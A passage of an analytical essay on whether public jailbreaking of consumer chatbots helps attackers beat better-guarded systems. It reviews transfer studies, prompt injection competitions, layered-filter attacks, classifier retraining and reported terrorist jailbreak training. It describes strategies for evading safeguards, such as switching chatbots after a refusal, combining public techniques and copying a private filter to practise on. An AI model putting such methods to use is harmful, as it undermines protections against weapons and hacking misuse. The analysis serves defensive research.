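Former members of one faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one for around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Foreign operatives, probably members of the Islamic State network, brought laptops and taught commanders to prompt and jailbreak chatbots (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). One former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these sessions.

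The claim holds up, although foreign operatives gave some of the training and only selected people received it. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They sent questions to the factions' own specialist units, which managed the accounts and subscriptions, returned answers and trained commanders. HSToday notes that this arrangement makes the capability more durable than any one member's knowledge. This is the clearest known case of an organisation accumulating lessons about filters.

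It is much harder to tell how good the group became at getting past refusals, because the evidence is testimony, without logs of the chatbots' answers. Former members described refusals as manageable, but they managed them partly by asking the foreign trainers for help or moving to another account. ASIS International adds that they switched to a different chatbot when one refused. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users got past "some safeguards". Much of the activity took place before Anthropic put weapons classifiers on its strongest models in 2025, and the study didn't test whether the group's methods would work against current filters.

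Some of the requests may have needed no evasion. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, reports on nearly 2,500 answers that 27 leading models gave to questions a terrorist might ask. Almost a third of the answers gave meaningful help, even though the testers asked each question only once and used no jailbreak. A group that is refused by one chatbot and answered by the next learns which chatbot to use, but this doesn't help it get past a well-guarded system.

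### Training data in the literal sense

Every attempt to get past a filter produces a record of a prompt and whether it got through. With enough of these records, someone can train an AI model to write prompts like the ones that succeeded, or give an existing model examples in its instructions. Refused prompts are also useful, as examples of what to avoid. Published jailbreaks are therefore training data for both attackers and defenders. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its classifiers' training material to look like known jailbreaks.

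A third approach is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that work. This requires a target to practise on and a way to score the results, but no records of other people's attempts. *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a CyberScoop podcast episode from September 2026, covers AI attackers trained this way. It also covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and then used successfully on frontier systems.

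Automation probably makes consumer products less important as a place to practise. Reinforcement learning can take an enormous number of attempts, which are cheaper and safer to make on an open-weight model than on a hosted chatbot. A sensible attacker would do most of the training there and use the commercial product only for a final check. But if the obstacle is a private classifier unlike anything they can download, they would have to practise on the classifier itself, as AISI did with its 660,000 queries.

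Jailbreaks written by people may still be very useful to such an attacker. Gasmi and colleagues note in their review of automated testing that AI systems that write jailbreaks often settle into a narrow range of similar attempts. In their tests, techniques that relied on psychological pressure did significantly better than technical ones. Online communities produce many techniques of the psychological kind, mainly by playing with consumer chatbots.

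### Prompts and skills

Suppose a group finds $r$ new jailbreaks a month, each with a half-life of $T$ months. (A jailbreak's half-life is the time after which it has a one-in-two chance of no longer working.) The group's stock of working jailbreaks grows at first, but then levels off at about

$$S \approx 1.44\, r\, T$$

because old ones stop working as fast as new ones arrive. If the group finds ten a month and the half-life is one month, it will have found 120 after a year, of which about 14 still work. Collecting for another year would add almost nothing. If the company patches twice as fast, the stock falls to about seven.

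In this simple model, the stock of working jailbreaks soon stops growing, but a group can keep getting better at finding new ones, which raises $r$. A group that becomes twice as good at finding them will hold about 29 working jailbreaks instead of 14, and patching individual prompts doesn't undo that improvement. The model assumes that every jailbreak is equally likely to be caught, but a rarely used one leaves fewer traces and should last longer.

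There is some evidence that general strategies survive patching. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, already public techniques. The companies could have read about each technique and had presumably blocked many of the prompts that used it, but the combinations still worked. The same techniques did not produce a comparable number of jailbreaks in the other two models, so a strategy can survive in general and still be useless against a particular target.

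Attackers also need skills other than jailbreaking, and some of these may be scarcer. In Talos's cases, the filters didn't stop novices or experts for long, and the outcome depended mostly on how much the person already knew about hacking. Novices got working tools that they couldn't improve or repair, while experts built pipelines for finding unknown software flaws.

Some of these groups depend on consumer products much more than others. Hobbyists rely on them almost entirely because they want to beat famous chatbots. Boko Haram's units also learned on them, because those were the tools their trainers taught. The criminals in the Talos logs were trying to get a job done, not rehearsing for a harder target, and whatever they learned about filters was incidental.

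When a filter stopped attackers, they tended to look for a weaker one. A Spanish-speaking attacker in Talos's report spent a long time trying to overcome a model's refusal to look for flaws in Telegram apps, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. Boko Haram's users also switched chatbots. The argument that consumer filters teach attackers assumes the opposite, that people practise on weak filters in order to beat strong ones. Attackers have a reason to do that only when the models with weak filters can't do what they need.

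## Whether a technique learned on one system works on another

An attacker who practises on a weak filter to beat a strong one assumes that techniques that work on the first will also work on the second. The claim about consumer filters depends on this assumption more than on any other. If techniques work only on the system where attackers found them, a million people could learn to jailbreak a public chatbot without making a better guarded system any easier to defeat.

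### Four kinds of transfer

A technique transfers between requests if it works for other questions, as a universal jailbreak does. It transfers between models if it also works on another model, whether from the same company or a different one. It transfers between filters if a disguise that gets past one classifier also gets past another. The claim about consumer filters is true only if techniques transfer from a lightly defended system to a heavily defended one. That can require all three kinds of transfer at once, plus a way past a classifier that the lightly defended system didn't have.

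Techniques seem to transfer most easily from one request to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that use tools and take actions) to break their rules. Most successful attacks suited only one task and one model. But one template, with little changed except the request, worked on 58% of the tasks with a Google model and 33% with Meta's Llama 3.3. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on 21 of 41 tasks and on nine models. Someone with such a template has little need to practise on each dangerous request separately.

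### A measure of transfer

To know whether practice on system A helps against system B, we need two success rates on B. One is the rate among techniques that worked on A, and the other is the rate among all the techniques the attacker tried. The measure is the first divided by the second:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{works on B} \mid \text{worked on A})}{P(\text{works on B})}$$

Suppose an attacker has 1,000 techniques, and 50 of them work on A. Ten of those 50 also work on B, and so do 5 of the 950 that failed on A. Techniques that worked on A then succeed on B 20% of the time, while the whole collection succeeds 1.5% of the time:

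$$L = \frac{10/50}{15/1000} = \frac{0.20}{0.015} \approx 13$$

If $L$ were 1, trying techniques on A first would not help. With $L$ at 13, an attacker choosing techniques at random would need about 67 attempts on B to find one that works, while an attacker who had practised on A would need about five. This difference matters most when attackers have reason to limit their attempts on B, for example because each one could lose them an account.

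Published studies usually report only the 20%. Without the 1.5%, we can't tell whether the techniques that worked on A were more likely than others to work on B, or whether B was just easy to break.

The ratio is also the same in both directions. Of the 15 techniques that work on B, 10 (67%) also work on A, which is about 13 times the 5% rate for the whole collection. But the success rate is 20% going from A to B and 67% going from B to A. Whenever B is harder to break than A, techniques transfer down to A at a higher rate than up to B, as a matter of arithmetic. A low rate of upward transfer therefore doesn't prove that practice on the weaker system was useless.

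### Why some techniques carry over

Text jailbreaks often work on several language models, but two research groups found that images designed to jailbreak one model failed on others. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) attribute the difference to where an attack acts. Data-space attacks change the input itself, such as the words of a prompt, while representation-space attacks change the numbers a model uses internally to represent the input.

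Their proof uses a very simple model, which turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ internal numbers, $\phi(x)$, and then takes a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

Now take a second model that scrambles the internal numbers with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate. It gives exactly the same output for every input:

$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{T} w) \cdot (Q^{-1} \phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

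Any change to the input has the same effect on both models, so a data-space attack transfers perfectly. But suppose the attacker adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers. The output of the first model changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and that of the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$, and these are equal only if the two sets of internal numbers happen to line up. If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second model the wrong way as the right way. For the strongest attack on the first model, the average size of the effect on the second, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is about

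$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 internal numbers, a common size for a language model, that is about 1.2%. The same deceptive input can mislead two models that encode the same information differently, but a change to one model's internal numbers does nothing useful when applied to the other's.

The experiments mostly agreed with the proof. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same design from different random starting points. Attacks on the images worked almost as well on classifiers the attacker hadn't used, while attacks on the internal layers mostly did not. Internal attacks that jailbroke one language model almost never worked on another. They also developed text attacks on pairs of models that handle both text and images, and tried them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0 to 100% and seemed higher on models built around the same language model as the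 original pair.

People who use a hosted chatbot can only send it inputs, so they can only learn about data-space attacks, the kind that can transfer. However, the proof assumes that the two models compute exactly the same thing, so it gives no reason to expect that a trick that gets past a chatbot's refusals would work on a separate weapons classifier.

Angell and colleagues found that similar models tend to share jailbreaks. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and compared the results across all 380 source-and-target pairs of 20 open-weight models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they also listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, and they treated two models as more similar the more their lists overlapped. Among highly similar pairs, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other. Some dissimilar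 pairs shared jailbreaks too. This is better evidence than a plain transfer rate because the team ran every technique on every model, including the techniques that failed.

Sometimes a technique fails on another model because that model isn't capable enough. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode some disguised requests that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. An attacker who practised only on the smaller model would discard those disguises, although they might have worked on the larger one.

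### Measured transfer between models

Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, measured how often jailbreaks generated on large models also work on very small ones. They generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts on three large open-weight models and ran them on six models with between 125 million and a billion parameters. The transfer rate for one family of automated attacks was as high as 88% between some pairs of models, while the rate for another never exceeded 53% and was mostly below 20%. Requests about hacking, violence, theft and misinformation often transferred more than 60% of the time, and those about fraud, drugs and cyberbullying transferred less often.

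These numbers probably make transfer look easier than it is, because some of the small models may have so little refusal training that a plain harmful request would have worked too. Cai and colleagues compared the jailbreaks with harmless prompts, but not with harmful prompts that had failed on the large models, so we can't calculate how much more often the jailbreaks worked on the small models than those failed prompts would have. This hardly matters for their purpose, which was to build a defense. A company can run each incoming prompt on a tiny model first and refuse it if enough of the tiny model's draft answers are unsafe. This method missed about 32% fewer jailbreaks on average than a filter that read only the prompt, and both accepted 98% of harmless prompts.

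The two competitions are more relevant to this question because participants attacked commercial models. In the 2026 competition, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts on 13 models. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in its final message. The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

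Attacks found on strong models transferred down very well. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Upward transfer was much worse, and it depended heavily on where the attack came from:

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Relative to all attempts on Opus 4.5 (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 12% | at least 24 times |
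| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | 2–10 times |
| Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model | 0% | 0 |

The last column is a rough empirical estimate of the ratio $L$. Practising on a closely related system from the same company seems to have helped a lot, on a competitor's product somewhat, and on this open-weight model not at all.

Some of this asymmetry follows from the arithmetic described above. 8.5% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, against 0.5% on Opus 4.5, so if 81% of the techniques that beat Opus also beat Gemini, under 5% of those that beat Gemini could beat Opus. But the Qwen result is probably too low for arithmetic alone to explain. People attacking a weak model can stop at the first thing that works, so they may never find the techniques needed to beat a strong one. Dziemian and colleagues similarly think that attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies that don't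 transfer to stronger ones.

The whole set of 2,679 attacks had a success rate of 2.5% on Opus and 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, each about five times that model's rate for all attempts. These figures are somewhat inflated because the set included attacks that people had first found on the model being tested. People had found 44 of the attacks on Opus, and at least half of those worked on it again. Without those 44, the rate on Opus falls to at most 1.7%, a little over three times the rate for all attempts.

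There are other reasons for caution. The 0.5% comes from live attempts, many of them rough drafts by people of very mixed skill, rather than from running one fixed set of techniques on every model. Participants could adapt an idea that worked on one model to the next, which may inflate transfer. The organisers ran each attack only once per model. They also had companies turn off any outside classifiers, so the competition tested only the models' trained behaviour.

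The earlier competition found the same general pattern on 22 models, and it also found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), summarises the 2026 results as showing that attacks transferred from more robust models to less robust ones but not the reverse. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) puts the share of attacks on the competition platform that work on other models at 15–50%. That range is hard to use here without knowing which models the attacks came from and which they were tried against.

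### Transfer between filters

Results on separate classifiers are fewer and more mixed. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) tested images altered to cause false alarms in the classifiers that screen pictures. The images fooled the classifier they were made for 76–86% of the time, but fooled the others only 0.7–3.7% of the time, because each classifier processes images in its own way. Attacks meant to bypass a classifier might transfer differently.

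For text, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found that the strongest attack it tested evaded one classifier 47% of the time. A second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, caught 75.5% of those evasions and missed the rest, so only about 12% of the attacks would have got past both. A second filter helps a good deal if it differs enough from the first.

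FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tested whole stacks of filters in a project called STACK. Its attack got harmful answers to 71% of a set of questions about catastrophic misuse when the attacker could see which layer had blocked a failed attempt. Conventional attacks had scored 0% on the same stack. When the team developed the attack on one stack and then used it on another, it got harmful answers to 33% of the questions.

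The 33% figure is probably the closest thing to a direct measurement of transfer to an unfamiliar system with several layers of defence. But FAR.AI built its stacks from open-weight models that were likely much smaller than commercial ones, and without the extensive training data behind Anthropic's classifiers. In one way, though, the test favoured the defence, since the filters could block up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than paying customers would accept.

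FAR.AI's advice to defenders is mostly about making practice less useful to attackers. It recommends that companies hide which layer blocked a request, including by giving every refusal the same format and delay. Anthropic's labelled refusals go against this advice. FAR.AI also recommends that companies keep the models they use as filters separate from any they release to the public, and that they test layered defences with attacks designed for layers, because the 0% success rate of conventional attacks was very misleading.

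A shared filter makes transfer much easier. AISI had tested its automated attack on Claude and reported scores only for Sonnet 4.5. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers ran the attack once against the deployed classifiers and tried the resulting jailbreak on Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past the biology classifier 92–100% of the time with all three models. Someone who practised on the cheapest model would therefore have had almost as much success against the classifier on the best one.

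By contrast, most of the other 27 jailbreaks in that study had evasion rates near zero, although experienced testers had developed many of them against deployed safeguards. Evidently, a jailbreak that gets past one version of a filter may not work on a later version.

### From weak defences to strong ones

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) appears to describe the four-model test that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite. FAR.AI used software to combine known techniques into several hundred thousand prompts, then tested them on the models with safeguards switched on. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. The two weak models were Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

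Hundreds of techniques worked on a weak system, but none was a universal jailbreak on a strong one, so the ratio $L$ can't be calculated here. FAR.AI estimates that breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58, but an attacker who spent that money would not have learned from these jailbreaks how to break Fable 5. FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the same software would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

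This is the best evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that people can learn on any weak chatbot and then defeat any strong one. It doesn't prove that the strong models are secure, because FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back and its headline figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. No one seems to have measured whether practising on weak models makes an expert better at defeating a strong one.

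### Whether a bypass yields useful help

Getting an answer is of little use if the answer is wrong. Complicated jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, and researchers call the loss a jailbreak tax. If a model scores $a_0$ on a test normally and $a_J$ when jailbroken, the tax is

$$\frac{a_0 - a_J}{a_0}$$

A model that drops from 80% to 60% has therefore lost a quarter of its performance.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how much performance models lose under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions, using the best of ten ways of asking in each case. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% on average. Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%, and even when jailbroken it scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. AISI's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

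Practice on a cheap, weak model can therefore make a jailbreak look worse than it is. A technique that gets garbled answers from Haiku may get good answers from Opus, provided it still gets past the filters. This makes weak models a poor place to learn which techniques are worth keeping.

Jailbreaks reduced performance more on difficult tasks than on simple ones. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recalling facts. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Even small losses add up over a long project. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its answers are independent, its chance of getting ten in a row right is about 35%. A loss of 7.7% lowers that chance to about 16%.

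Some complex disguises got past the classifier 52–92% of the time, but they also reduced the model's performance by roughly a third. AISI's attack was the only one that usually evaded the classifier and reduced performance only slightly on all three guarded models. The 7.7% average comes mostly from jailbreaks that today's classifier would stop, so it doesn't mean that a typical attacker can get nearly full performance from Opus.

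The study tested five models, all from Anthropic, using harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. A novice trying to build a weapon has no list of options to choose from. Still, we shouldn't rely on jailbreaks to ruin a model's answers, and the study recommends that companies not do so when they argue that a model is safe.

### Practising on open-weight models instead

The more reliably techniques transfer between systems, the less attackers need consumer products for practice, because they can do most of the work on an open-weight model. Withholding the filters from consumer products would then hardly affect these attackers but would inconvenience everyone else, which is a serious objection to doing so.

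The objection depends on techniques transferring from open-weight models to well-guarded commercial ones, and the evidence for that is mixed. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks developed on open-weight models partly transfer to other models, and transfer better from stronger models to weaker ones than the reverse. None of the attacks developed on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, but at least 12% of those developed on Sonnet 4.5, a consumer product, did. On that evidence, attackers learned something from a consumer product that they did not learn from an open-weight model.

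But Sonnet differed from Qwen in two ways unrelated to being a consumer product. It was much harder to break, so the attacks that beat it were better, and it came from the same developer as Opus. An open-weight model with equally strong refusal training might have been just as good to practise on. Attackers can also make a private model more useful for practice. Angell and colleagues found that training an open-weight model to imitate another model's harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer better between the two. This training requires access to the target's ordinary answers but not to its safety filters, so hiding the filters wouldn't prevent it.

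In the imitation experiments, the similarity between the two models' lists rose quickly and then levelled off. In one case it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 would be a complete match. All the models were open-weight and had at most 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well imitation would work against a large commercial model. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should rely more on external classifiers, which are separate from the model an attacker would imitate.

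The objection is weakest for a private classifier, which attackers can reach only through a product that uses it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) found that a commercial chatbot's public answers can be enough to build a copy of its filter that predicts the filter's decisions fairly well. An attacker could then practise on the copy in private, but only because the public could query the original.

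An attacker's skill may also transfer even when particular prompts don't. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that an AI attacker trained against one frontier model could be reused successfully against others. If skill does transfer, success depends on whether the attacker trained against a difficult target, and hosted commercial models are often harder to attack than open-weight ones.

On balance, the objection is fairly strong for a chatbot's ordinary refusals, since withholding them would probably gain very little. It is weak for a private classifier that a consumer product shares with a high-stakes system, because withholding the consumer version would remove something that attackers can't easily replace.

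### What evidence would settle it

To separate the two contributions, we need to know how much testing on a consumer product helps an attacker who has already practised on an open-weight model. Suppose 200 techniques work on the open-weight model, and 4 of them, or 2%, work on a high-stakes system. Forty of the 200 also work on a consumer product, including 3 of the 4. An attacker who tries only those 40 on the high-stakes system raises the success rate from 2% to 7.5%, and cuts the expected number of attempts per success from 50 to about 13. If the 40 had included only one of the 4, the success rate would have been 2.5%, and testing on the consumer product would have added almost nothing.

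No published study seems to have measured this. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves a simpler question for future work, which is whether failures found on one open-weight model predict failures in commercial models under comparable policies and budgets. Much of the data may already exist, because AISI and CAISI have the full records of the 2026 competition, including the failed attempts. Rerunning a random sample of those failed attempts on every model would supply the missing half of the ratio $L$, at least for prompt injection.

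A controlled experiment would be better still. Researchers could give three groups of similarly skilled testers the same time and budget to prepare for attacking a heavily guarded test system. One group would practise only on open-weight models, another on a consumer product whose classifier is unrelated to the test system's, and the third on a consumer product that shares the test system's classifier. Every tester would then get the same small number of attempts on the test system, with harmless questions standing in for dangerous ones. If the third group did much better than the other two, companies would have a good reason to stop sharing classifiers between consumer products and high-stakes systems. If all three did about equally well, withholding consumer filters would be hard to justify on these grounds.

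When someone gets past the filters on a heavily guarded model, the company could also check its logs to see whether the same technique appeared earlier on one of its cheaper products, and how often it had failed there first. This check would miss attackers who practised elsewhere or switched accounts, so it would give a lower limit on how much attackers learn from consumer products.

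## What defenders learn from the same traffic

The main reply to the claim that consumer filters teach attackers is that companies can learn from the same attempts. The public discovers most jailbreaks on a company's own servers, where the company can find them in its logs and use them as training material. A company that learns faster than its attackers could end up with better filters than it would have had without those attempts.

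### From a logged jailbreak to a new filter

Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak that the real-time filters miss, and thousands of people try it. The company may still learn of it from slower checks of its logs, an employee who sees the post, or an outside tester who reports it. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside researchers often lack a good channel for such reports.

Someone then has to label the logged exchanges, because people try a popular jailbreak on everything from bomb recipes to rude poems, and a weapons classifier should block only some of the answers. But a few labelled examples make a poor training set, because a classifier could memorise their wording. So the company has a language model write many variants that apply the same jailbreak to other harmful requests.

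Next, the company retrains the classifier on the variants, older jailbreaks and many harmless requests. It usually doesn't retrain the chatbot itself, because retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive. *JailbreaksOverTime* notes that, for this reason, trained refusals are often months behind the latest jailbreaks.

Before release, the company checks for false positives by running the new classifier on harmless requests. If a service handles 10 million harmless requests a day, blocking 0.1% of them instead of 0.05% means wrongly blocking 5,000 more. The company can make the classifier less strict, but then some jailbreaks get through again. It can also run the classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did with its 2026 version, to see what it would have blocked. The company should also rerun old jailbreaks, in case the update has made any of them work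 again. OpenAI did this for a model it released in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports no material regressions.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 illustrates most of the loop. According to OpenAI, automated searches for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time. The best jailbreak barely affected the model's skill. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary model. With the safety filters on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and after OpenAI improved the filters, it succeeded on none. This is a good result, but it covers only one jailbreak, which OpenAI had found itself and could study closely.

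### Learning from one example

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a handful of examples would be enough to block a whole class of attacks. They used six published jailbreak methods, three language models and a small open-weight classifier that checked each prompt. They took one successful example of each method, had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it, and retrained the classifier on the imitations and a set of ordinary requests.

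The success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same six methods, and by a factor of more than 15 when the team altered the methods. An attack that had worked half the time would now work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3% if altered. The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before. A cheaper response, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also worked well against the original methods but less well against the altered ones.

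These models are now old, and the experiment favoured the defence in two ways. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the retrained classifier. They also assumed that a company can recognise a successful jailbreak after the fact. Their method speeds up everything that follows detection, but a careful attacker will mainly try to avoid being detected.

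### Filters that go out of date

A company that stops retraining its classifier will gradually miss more jailbreaks. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from between February and December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false positives held to 0.1% of harmless prompts. This required no new human labels, because each week the classifier labelled the latest prompts itself and the team added them to the training data. Having people label every prompt would have worked no better.

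This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's classifier to recognise most of this week's. When a completely new technique appears, the classifier may label it harmless and then train on that mistake. The team built a second detector for these cases. It takes the reusable part of a suspicious prompt and tests whether that part also gets a model to answer other questions known to be harmful. The detector caught some new attacks that the classifier missed, but it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts. At a million harmless prompts a day, that would be 10,000 false alarms, so the team suggests using the detector to alert human analysts and not for automatic retraining.

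We can't learn much from the dataset about attackers who keep their techniques to themselves. It draws many of its jailbreaks from a public website, in proportion to their popularity there, and covers only reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by people. The team also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

### Old attacks against current filters

Many studies of jailbreaks test a model without the filters that usually surround it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten jailbreak methods on seven language models with several existing filters added. They paired each of 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic to measure how often the filters blocked legitimate questions. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter, so earlier studies probably overstated how well the methods would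 work in practice. Some of the more advanced attacks evaded detection but were less successful overall.

"At least one filter" is a generous standard, because the filters differed widely in what they caught. On one of Meta's models, a single method got 76% of its prompts past OpenAI's moderation service and none past Meta's PromptGuard. A company doesn't know in advance which filter will catch the next attack, and running all of them would block more harmless requests. If six filters each wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block nearly 6%.

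PromptGuard's perfect score may also be partly due to strict filtering. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks when it was set to wrongly block no more than 1% of harmless prompts. The two studies used different jailbreaks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But Xin and colleagues also conclude that filters need a better balance between catching attacks and letting ordinary questions through.

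### Constitutional Classifiers in public and paid tests

Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. Participants spent over 3,700 hours on it, and the AI Security Institute counts only one fully successful attack. Anthropic reports about 300,000 chats and says four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic presumably learned what that person learned about beating the system, and also got a record of all the attempts that failed.

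The classifiers of that period were expensive and blocked too much. They added about 23% to the cost of running the model and would have refused 0.38% of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2026 version refuses 0.05%. It needs 3.5% as much computing as their implementation of the older design, and a fortieth as much as their first exchange classifier. If the older design still added 23% to costs, the new one would add less than 1%.

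The redesign explains only part of the drop in refusals. The older design was refusing just 0.073% of real traffic by the time of the comparison, so most of the drop had come earlier.

The new version also did better in paid tests. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the older design, and one in about 198,000 attempts on the new version. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find.

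One vulnerability is a small number to draw conclusions from. At the old rate, we would expect about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be roughly

$$e^{-3.7}(1 + 3.7) \approx 0.12$$

So if the new version were no harder to break than the old one, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of doing this badly. The new version is probably stronger, but the test doesn't show by how much. The results also depend on who does the testing. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for an intermediate version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

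Anthropic clearly reuses what testers find. To compare classifiers fairly, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work had never gone into classifier training, which implies that other testers' work had. But retraining alone could not have fixed the weaknesses that prompted the redesign, because the old output classifier had no access to the request.

### Hours needed to find a jailbreak

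The AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The times in the table come from several tests, and the first four are in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

| System | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Newer of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
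| A single well-guarded model | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| The same well-guarded model | Other harmful requests | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Hacking | Often within hours |

The rise from 10 minutes to over seven hours is what we would expect if the retraining loop works. AISI's experts beat the older model with a public jailbreak, but had to invent a new one for the newer model. Blocking known jailbreaks slows experts down but doesn't stop them. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to invent such an attack.

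Companies don't apply this effort evenly. On the same kind of biology request, two recent models from different companies took 30 minutes and 5 hours to break, and an open-weight model took 20 minutes. More capable models were not much harder to break in a public competition, where capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI credits the gains mainly to the work companies put into their defences.

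Filters against hacking have since become harder to beat. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its filters several times, but AISI couldn't confirm that the final version fixed the problem. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a similar time for the chatbot that was OpenAI's newest in May, and probably describes the same test.

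AISI then broke the filters meant to stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with hacking. It succeeded in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks did not seem to make the model less capable. A real attacker would need longer, because AISI could see the exact policy, the reasoning of the AI system that enforced it, and the classifiers' labels as it worked. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

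Four private testing firms found no jailbreak for GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock forbidden behaviour while leaving the model capable. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added defences against them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from how OpenAI builds such tests, since the system card says the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were designed to beat earlier models.

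Hours are a crude measure partly because the attackers also improve. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that whenever defenders made progress, the team developed more sophisticated attacks. If a new model takes six hours to break, just as the last one did, both sides may have improved a lot. OpenAI likewise says that its long-standing testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. This is some of the better evidence that practising on filters makes people better at beating them, although these testers are professionals who get far more feedback than the public does.

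### Whether public traffic is necessary

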